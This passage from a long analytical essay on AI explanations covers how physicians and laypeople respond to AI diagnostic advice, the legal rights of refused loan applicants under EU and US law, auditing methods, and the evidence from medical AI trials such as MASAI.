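This is a pessimistic case, because some wrong advice calls a mole a melanoma, and following it leads only to an unnecessary visit. If the extra mistakes and extra correct answers had the same mix of melanomas and moles, the weighting would affect both equally and the threshold would stay at 57.5%. The true threshold is probably between these two cases. Xu and colleagues don't break down each display's effect by type of photo, but across all displays, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on moles and only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.553). So the AI helped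 laypeople mostly by reducing false alarms.

### How well the physicians resisted wrong advice

Working alone, the physicians gave the right disease as their first diagnosis for only 11.5% of the photos. The AI's advice raised this by an average of 21.5 points, to about 33%. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes.

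But when people are right only 11.5% of the time, their accuracy can't fall much further. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the score. The laypeople's task also showed more clearly whether people followed bad advice, because it had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one was right.

Laypeople might look as resilient as the physicians on a similar task. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a trial in which people correctly identified skin conditions from photos 7.9% of the time without AI and 22.8% with it. Because their accuracy without AI was already so low, wrong advice could have lowered it by 8 points at most, whereas Xu and colleagues' laypeople lost 21 points.

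The physicians also made poor use of good advice. Copying every AI answer would have made them right about 80% of the time instead of 33%. Even counting all three of their diagnoses, they were right only about 60% of the time, so in roughly a fifth of cases they left out a correct diagnosis that the AI had shown them. They may have had good reason to doubt the AI, since they had only a single photo and no medical history. Still, their resistance to wrong advice is less impressive if they also resisted correct advice.

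The medical students make a fairer comparison because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they got some photos right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. Both differences were significant.

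However, this measure also counts students as deferential if they ignore the AI completely but cannot name the disease in either of the photos the AI got wrong. People with less knowledge would therefore tend to seem more deferential even if they followed the AI no more often. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate on their own (65.8%) than the others (72.5%). The people who most need help may be the easiest to mislead, but counting how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer would test this better.

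### Whether physicians do better without reasons

Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with the saliency map, 21.0 with similar photos and 17.7 with the written explanation. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the prediction.

That is true of the averages, but the experiment does not establish that explanations make physicians worse. The 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and the written explanation was not significant (p = 0.268 in the preprint's main text, 0.205 in a supplementary table). The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the written explanation. The ranking also changes when all three diagnoses count, with the saliency map showing the largest gain, at 48.8 points, compared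 with 45.0 for the bare prediction and 36.9 for the written explanation.

Written explanations helped physicians judge how far to trust their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. This could matter more to a patient than a few points of accuracy, because a physician who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a biopsy or send the patient to a dermatologist. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made laypeople's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

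These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists gained most from step-by-step reasoning. But much of that gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In the skin experiment, a separate system had already made the diagnosis, so the written reasons could not improve it. Neither experiment shows that written reasons make experts more or less accurate when the advice stays the same.

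The experts also differed. The radiologists were specialists, while primary care physicians see skin disease along with everything else. Skin specialists do seem to gain a little from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, tested 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless moles, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

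A gain of 2.8 points is well within the range consistent with Xu and colleagues' data for primary care physicians, so the two studies don't contradict each other. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. These increases are good only if they were larger when the system was right than when it was wrong.

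### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The researchers then hid the AI's answer and asked these participants to reconsider. Laypeople's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so they seem to have kept whatever they had taken from the advice.

The order made little difference to final accuracy. Laypeople who saw the AI first scored within 0.5 points of those who didn't, and physicians within 2.0 points, and neither difference was significant.

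More people counted as deferential when the AI's answer came first. The increase averaged 8.4 points among laypeople and was 19.0 points among physicians who saw written explanations. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the physicians' increase shrank to 12.1 points and was not significant (p = 0.150), though Columbia DBMI describes it as a weak point in their defences. When physicians saw only the AI's prediction, it made practically no difference whether the prediction came first.

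None of the increases among laypeople was significant either. But people deferred more when the AI answered first in seven of the eight comparisons (four displays for each group), so there may well be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice almost equally often in either order. Asking people to answer first is a sensible precaution, but it may not keep them from following wrong advice.

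### Checking a view and forming one

According to Xu, the groups differ because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, so they catch a bad explanation. He told Zewe that a layperson may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

Written text suits this second use particularly well. People have to interpret a saliency map or compare similar photos, but a paragraph or a few bullet points can give them a complete story. Xu and colleagues suggest that the text may even change what people see. Someone who reads "irregular border" may look at the photo again and see a ragged edge on an ordinary mole.

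The experiment did not test this account directly, and some of the results fit it poorly. The laypeople whose accuracy fell by 21.1 points had given an answer before they saw the AI's, but they knew too little to check their own. Physicians often changed their minds, and their accuracy nearly tripled, so in many cases they must have adopted a diagnosis that they had not put first, or perhaps not thought of at all. They may have recognised the right disease once they saw its name. If so, experts are protected mainly by their knowledge of the subject and less by having a diagnosis in mind beforehand, and asking laypeople to commit to an answer first cannot give them that knowledge.

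Knowledge can also mislead experts about the AI system itself. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine being hired to recommend or reject image classifiers. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students could not. All the classifiers were supposedly 97% accurate. The researchers gave each one a made-up heat map and a made-up score for how faithful the map was to the classifier. The map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very high or very low.

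Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose for the X-ray task:

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, when faithfulness was high | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, when faithfulness was low | +1.11 | 0 |
| High faithfulness instead of low, when the area was relevant | +0.82 | +0.32 |
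| High faithfulness instead of low, when the area was irrelevant | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Doctors cared mostly about whether the map agreed with what they already knew. One wrote that this was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score. Only the doctors' first two differences were significant.

Han and colleagues also reversed the roles by teaching the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then judged classifiers by whether the map highlighted the right part of the wing, while the doctors did not. This suggests that knowledge of the subject causes the habit, whatever a person's profession.

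The researchers also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons that tested it was significant, the one among the doctors judging butterflies. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, repeat both conclusions as if they were equally well supported. The laypeople could use faithfulness only because the researchers gave them a score for it. No display in the skin experiment included such a score, so laypeople reading GPT-4V's reasons could not know that another system had made the diagnosis.

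The doctors' habit probably does limited harm when they are treating a patient, because they can compare the diagnosis with the X-ray. It is more dangerous when they are deciding whether to recommend a system, as Han and colleagues asked them to do. A program that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains could come with an unfaithful map that highlights the lung. A doctor helping a hospital choose software might approve the program because the map looks right, and the program would then miss patients who have not yet been treated with a drain.

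## People affected by decisions, auditors and regulators

When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant has usually never seen the software or had a say in choosing it. To accept the refusal, they need grounds to believe that the bank had the right facts and applied its own rules to them correctly. They also need grounds to believe that the refusal was lawful, for example that the rules did not penalise people for their ethnic origin. An applicant who doubts either needs a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision.

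Auditors and regulators have to judge whether a system treats thousands of people lawfully. They need evidence that does not depend on the claims of the company they are examining.

### One loan refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a woman asks for a loan of €10,000 from a lender that requires 60 points. The lender gives one point for each €1,000 of yearly income, up to 45. It gives 20 points for having no debts, and one fewer for each €500 owed. A clean payment record earns 20 points, and a record with one missed payment earns 5. Up to 10 more points depend on how well past borrowers in the applicant's neighbourhood repaid their loans.

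| | On her file | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €28,000 | 28 | 38 | 30 |
| Debts | €5,000 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Payment record | One missed payment | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Neighbourhood | Below average | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | | 47 | 68 | 60 |

The missed payment on her file belongs to another customer with the same name. With a correct file, she would have 62 points and get the loan.

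The lender could give her its main reasons. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on income (10 points) and payment record (7 points), so the lender names those two. She knows she has never missed a payment, so she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. But she doesn't learn how close she came to approval, or that her neighbourhood counted.

It could instead give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision: "Had your income been €41,000, we would have accepted you." She would then know exactly how much more she needs to earn, but she would have no reason to suspect the missed payment. She may spend years trying to raise her income by €13,000 when a letter would have been enough.

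Or the lender could describe its general procedure, saying that it scores income, debts, payment record and neighbourhood. Only this explanation mentions the neighbourhood. The applicant could take it to a consumer group, which might ask whether the lender is marking down districts where many immigrants live. But this explanation doesn't tell her which factors hurt her own application.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can produce them without understanding how its model works. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the task is to find the altered data *x′* that solve:

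minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

Here *d* measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The company only has to try altering the facts and see when the decision changes. Because the result comes from the model's own decisions, it is necessarily true of the model, unlike LIME's approximations.

However, someone has to choose *d*. If *d* counts the number of facts changed, raising her income to €41,000 and deleting the missed payment are equally close, because each changes one fact. Designers often allow only changes that a person could make in future. That rule would exclude deleting the missed payment, because nobody can change their past, so the applicant would never learn about the lender's mistake.

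### A refusal over €10 a month

In an Austrian case, the explanation a woman received did not match the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU outlines the case in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), and gives the details in its judgment. A mobile phone operator refused the woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy.

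CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

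CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the company had told her enough, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in a Vienna court. The court could not work out what to order the company to disclose, so it appointed an expert and later referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

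CK had neither the assessment the operator had relied on nor an explanation of how the company had arrived at it. The explanation she did receive apparently described a different result, so clearer language would not have helped her. The city had the power to enforce the ruling but seems to have accepted the company's account without checking it. The Vienna court had the power to check and was willing to, but it needed the expert because it lacked the technical knowledge.

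### What the GDPR gives the applicant

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can usually contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice of the EU has tied explanation to those rights, since people can hardly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

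The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. Sending a formula or describing every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain even when the system is complex.

The judges suggested a counterfactual as one acceptable form of explanation. A national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. In the loan example, the sentence about an income of €41,000 might meet that standard without revealing the false missed payment. A refused applicant should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data the company holds about them, which Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a separate right to see.

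If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so lenders could avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal with a click. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably still falls outside Article 22.

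These rules may change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on proposed amendments to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Commission had proposed changes to Article 22, but an early draft of the member states' text appeared to drop them, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

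### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person helps to make. Someone can ask an organisation to explain a decision about them made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain the AI system's role in its procedure and the main elements of its decision.

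The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It excludes most medical devices because the Act treats them as high-risk under a different heading. A patient whose doctor relied on the Singapore X-ray program would therefore generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if the clinic were in Europe.

The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR. It could still matter a good deal to applicants whose loan officer really weighed the score, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover them.

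Two other articles concern the people who use the system. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations using them instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output. Where relevant, the instructions should also cover its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Awareness of this bias may not help much by itself, since the breast screening readers who missed cancers with AI help were experienced and free to overrule the program.

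The EU postponed both articles in July 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A design lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay in use without meeting the new requirements until its developer changes it significantly, so many applicants may deal with older systems for years.

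It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes most of the Act apply from 2 August 2026 and does not postpone Article 86. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the same date, though it predates the postponement. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. That seems the more natural reading, although the Act does not settle the point.

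Applicants also need to know that an AI system was involved before they can ask about it. The Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them, but that duty is in the postponed part of the Act.

### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify a consumer of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also be faithful to the decision, meaning they must be factors the lender actually scored or considered.

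The notice can still be terse. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets lenders write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or why it matters. Lenders do not have to say what would have changed the decision.

Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives applicants some of the information that the reasons leave out. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The woman in the example could use these rights to find out whose missed payment was on her file.

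European and American law therefore already give different explanations to different audiences:

| Who receives it | Source of the duty | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant in the EU | GDPR; AI Act, Article 86 | A plain account of how the lender used their data, or of the AI system's role |
| Refused applicant in the US | Regulation B | The lender's principal reasons |
| Lender | AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and guidance on interpreting the output |
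| Loan officer overseeing the system | AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand its limits, resist automation bias and overrule it |
| Data protection authority or court | GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Information the company wants to withhold from the applicant |

If a lender sent an applicant the developer's accuracy tables, they would not tell her why she was refused. The tables are an explanation that the law intends for the lender.

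### Evidence for auditors and regulators

Developers' own documents are the easiest evidence for an auditor to get, but they are often poor. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, which are developers' summaries of their models, that found the information uneven and often lacking. They also cite research suggesting that these documents may not contain what regulators need to enforce the law. A document can also be out of date within a week if the system changes. Voluntary disclosure can decline too. Scores on a Stanford index of AI developers' openness fell by an average of 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

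The expert in CK's case drew up a better list of evidence. As the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU records, she or he wanted the company to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

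With the first four items, someone could recalculate CK's score. The last item would let them check that the company used that formula, because a formula made up afterwards to justify one score would probably not fit a year of other people's scores. The last item is the hardest to give to an applicant because it contains other people's information, but a court can examine it on her behalf.

An auditor may have much less than this. With query access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot look inside it or at the company's records. This is still enough for some important findings. In the loan example, the auditor could resubmit the woman's application several times, raising only her income, and find that the lender accepts it at €41,000. With an address in the best neighbourhood, the same application succeeds at €35,000. She therefore needs €6,000 more income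 than she would with that address, and the auditor can prove this without seeing the formula. By repeating the test with many applications, the auditor could find out whether the districts that lose points are those where many immigrants live.

Query access would not reveal the false missed payment, because the auditor chooses the facts in each test. The results show how the model handles those facts, not whether the lender's files are right. In CK's case, queries could have shown what score the company's model gave for her data, but only records could show which score the phone operator had received. Queries also can't show whether loan officers overrule the system or accept everything it recommends.

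An audit that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. An auditor can prove that address matters with one pair of applications that differ only in address and get different results. Identical results across many such pairs don't prove that address never matters, because it may matter only in a few combinations of inputs, and even a system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible combinations.

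The auditor also has to trust that the system answering the queries is the one customers get. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and switched on the full pollution controls. A company could similarly give an auditor a version of its model with fewer faults. To rule this out, an auditor can rerun applications the lender has already decided and compare the results with the lender's records.

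Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that being able to query a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to be able to examine the model's internal workings, training data and documentation, as well as the developer's own test results. Internal access lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing inputs. They still need outside tests, because complex models are opaque even to their developers.

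The AI Act gives regulators more than query access. The authorities that supervise high-risk systems can get the documentation and the data used to train and test them. They can demand the source code if they need it and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask for the documentation through the supervising authority and can request new tests if the documentation does not show whether someone's rights were violated.

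Developers and users must also keep a high-risk system's logs, generally for at least six months, which would have been far too short for CK. Financial rules may require banks to keep them longer.

### Explanations chosen to make a decision look fair

A lender that must explain its decisions can still choose which true explanation to give. The reasons for refusing the woman depend on whom the lender compares her with. Compared with all applicants, she is weakest on income and payment record. Compared with applicants who only just passed, she is 6 points behind on payment record, 4 on neighbourhood, 2 on income and 1 on debts, so a lender that gives two reasons would have to mention the neighbourhood. The commentary on Regulation B accepts either comparison, so a lender that expected trouble over neighbourhoods could compare her with all applicants instead.

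Checking explanations for faithfulness would not expose this, because both lists contain factors that really lowered her score. Asking applicants whether they were satisfied would not expose it either. In the loan experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, people trusted a biased model more when charts made its bias harder to notice.

Regulators could set the method in advance, so that lenders could not pick a convenient comparison for each refusal. They could also require a counterfactual for every factor that lowered the applicant's score by more than a few points. The lender would then have had to mention both the missed payment and the neighbourhood. But a lender that knows the method can still design its score to avoid this, for instance by splitting the neighbourhood into several small factors that each fall below the limit. Longer lists are also harder for applicants to read, which conflicts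 with the GDPR's requirement that explanations be concise.

Another reply is that an explanation commits the lender to a claim that others can test. If the lender tells one applicant that an income of €41,000 would have been enough, and refuses another whose file is the same except for an income of €42,000, its explanation was false or its rule has changed. A single applicant would hardly ever find this out, but a consumer organisation that collected hundreds of refusal letters might. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. Pooling the explanations would probably make challenges more effective than reading each one alone.

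Regulators can also reject individual explanations as evidence of fairness. Discrimination is a difference in how a lender treats people, so finding it requires comparing their cases, as the auditor did by changing the address. This is the most convincing of the three replies, because the audit's result doesn't depend on which reasons the lender chose to give. The woman would still need the lender's reasons and her file, since a lender could pass a discrimination audit and keep refusing her over someone else's missed payment.

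## When testing can replace explanation

A refused loan applicant can use an explanation to find a mistake in her file. A woman waiting for a mammogram result has no similar use for an explanation of how a program scored her image. She needs to know that screening with the program finds cancers at least as well as screening without it, which a test can show. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about how many other people testing can serve in place of explanation, and about how good the test has to be.

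### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When he wrote, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain.

London contrasts medicine with engineering. An engineer can justify a bridge's design from theory because the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete, but medical theory is patchy and has often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Where theory is this unreliable, a careful test is better evidence than an explanation. If a health service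 chooses a less accurate program because people can understand it, some patients will die of diseases that the more accurate program would have found.

The comparison with drugs is limited because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a program can change with an update and the images it receives change with the scanner. London allows for this by asking health services to use a program only for the task they have tested it on, and to keep checking its accuracy as conditions change.

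A well-known case shows why a test must match the task the system will be used for. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated those with asthma as lower risk than the rest. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who needed intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

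London replies that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision without a new test. That is true, but someone has to notice that the decision is different. Testing the network on more old records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. A trial of the actual decision would reveal it, but possibly after some patients were harmed. A doctor reading a simple model could have spotted the odd rule about asthma before anyone used the model.

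### Relying on a process nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a good record can justify belief. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If it gives trustworthy doses most of the time, hospital staff are justified in believing its next one, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The staff need evidence of that reliability, and Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds:

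- comparisons of the program's output with known solutions and experimental data;
- checks that its results do not depend on arbitrary details of the model;
- its record of past successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

They add that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to be safe. Explaining how the program reached its prediction would not settle their disagreement either, because they disagree about which risk to take.

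Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations give people a reason to trust a program. A heat map or decision tree usually comes from a second program, and looking at it gives a doctor no reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly. This is a good objection to explanations that developers add afterwards, but not to models simple enough to follow directly. Durán and Jongsma's only comment on such models is that building them might defeat the purpose of using AI. They would still count some insight into a program's workings as further evidence of its reliability.

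The case against explanation is strongest for decisions about one patient. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors well-founded trust in a particular output. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not what in that part mattered, so the doctor has to guess whether the reason was good. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, both where developers built the program and elsewhere.

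Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports a comparison of seven kinds of heat map with radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. Every kind did worse than the radiologists, and the best one fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. A badly placed heat map may misdescribe what the program did, or it may correctly show that the program relied on the wrong area, which is a useful warning. A doctor with a patient waiting cannot tell which has happened.

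Testing is also the basis of the expert certification that Afroogh and colleagues propose. A certificate is meant to support reliance based on consistent performance, which they distinguish from confidence based on understanding or familiarity. It would not cover how the system works inside, which they leave to specialists to study. They criticize only explanations added to opaque systems, not models that people can understand from the start.

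### Learning a system by working with it

Wood suggests that trust can instead come from experience with the particular system. He focuses on soldiers and doctors, who may have to decide quickly when lives are at stake. An AI system that adapts to its surroundings will never be wholly predictable, so no explanation can remove all the uncertainty. But people already work well with dogs, whose reasoning they cannot inspect either. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as "handlers" instead of users. A handler trains with the system, learns what it does well and badly, and takes responsibility for the result. Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and treats the comparison as a starting point.

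The comparison with a search dog depends on feedback. A handler can hide explosives in a training yard and see within minutes whether the dog finds them. A radiologist could get similar feedback by practising with the program on old films whose outcomes the hospital knows, but would learn very little from daily work, where a missed cancer may take years to appear. General expertise does not replace this practice, since even very experienced breast screening readers can miss cancers when a program does not mark them. A manufacturer's update can also suddenly change how the program behaves, a problem that dog handlers do not face.

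Letting people try things out seems to help them understand a system. Afroogh and colleagues cite Robert Hoffman's review of 34 systems that explain AI. Interactive explanations, which adapt as the person uses them, contributed most to people's understanding, but developers used them least.

### Models people can follow from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable but concludes that developers should instead build models that people can follow from the start. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, while one that sometimes fails to match shouldn't be relied on when a patient's life or a defendant's freedom is at stake.

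This policy would have a serious drawback if understandable models were much less accurate, as London assumes they sometimes are. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off, particularly for data made up of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Rudin and others built a three-rule model for predicting rearrest in Florida. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret.

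*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states Rudin's proposal as a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no understandable model is similarly accurate. It is very hard to prove that no such model exists, so the rule would probably end the use of opaque models for these decisions, as the paper acknowledges.

For bail and credit, the rule seems reasonable, since a simple model often does as well as an opaque one and lets a defendant check the facts behind a score. The rule is harder to apply to mammograms, because a single pixel means nothing and no short list of criteria will find a tumour. In screening, the choice may be between a program that people understand and one that finds more cancers.

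A less accurate program can be the better choice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that patients benefit only through what doctors do with a program's output. Suppose an opaque program is right 92% of the time and an understandable one 90%. If doctors catch more of the second program's mistakes, their patients may be better off with it. Finding out whether this happens also requires testing, but of doctors and programs together.

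### How a bad program can pass a test

A program can score well without having learned what its developers wanted. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. The model could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, and that alone was a good predictor of pneumonia.

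On new films from the same two places, the model scored 0.93 on the measure used for the bail tools, where guessing scores 0.5. On films from a third hospital system, it scored 0.82. Ranking the films from the first two places only by where they came from would have scored 0.86.

Testing at a different hospital exposed this problem, which a test at the original hospitals would have missed. The case is therefore a stronger argument against poor tests than against testing. But as with the horse classifier, the lower score did not show the cause, and Zech and colleagues had to investigate the model to find it.

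An average can also hide poor results on the cases that matter. Suppose a program is right on 950 of 1,000 films (95%), made up of 882 of 900 ordinary films (98%) and 68 of 100 films taken at the bedside (68%). A doctor who relied on the 95% average for a bedside film would trust the program far too much.

Testing each group separately helps, as long as the groups are large enough. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. They estimate that checking it properly for one group of women requires data on 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Only 1,132 of the women had mixed ethnicity recorded, and 21 of them had cancer. For small groups, and for combinations such as older women with dense breasts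 and an unusual scanner, there may never be enough cases. Good average accuracy gives little assurance to a patient who differs from the people tested in some way that matters.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, which took place at four sites in Sweden, is the best test of AI in breast screening so far. It avoids many of these problems by measuring what happened to the women screened. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

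Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. The program also marked suspicious areas.

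The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. A screening method that misses fewer dangerous cancers should lead to fewer of these. After excluding 19 women, the researchers found:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
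| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. At the upper end of that interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about 3 more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

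The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which both ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* present as a reduction due to AI. A difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The same caution applies to the numbers of cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 with AI and 59 without), which Gommers and colleagues report descriptively, without a statistical test.

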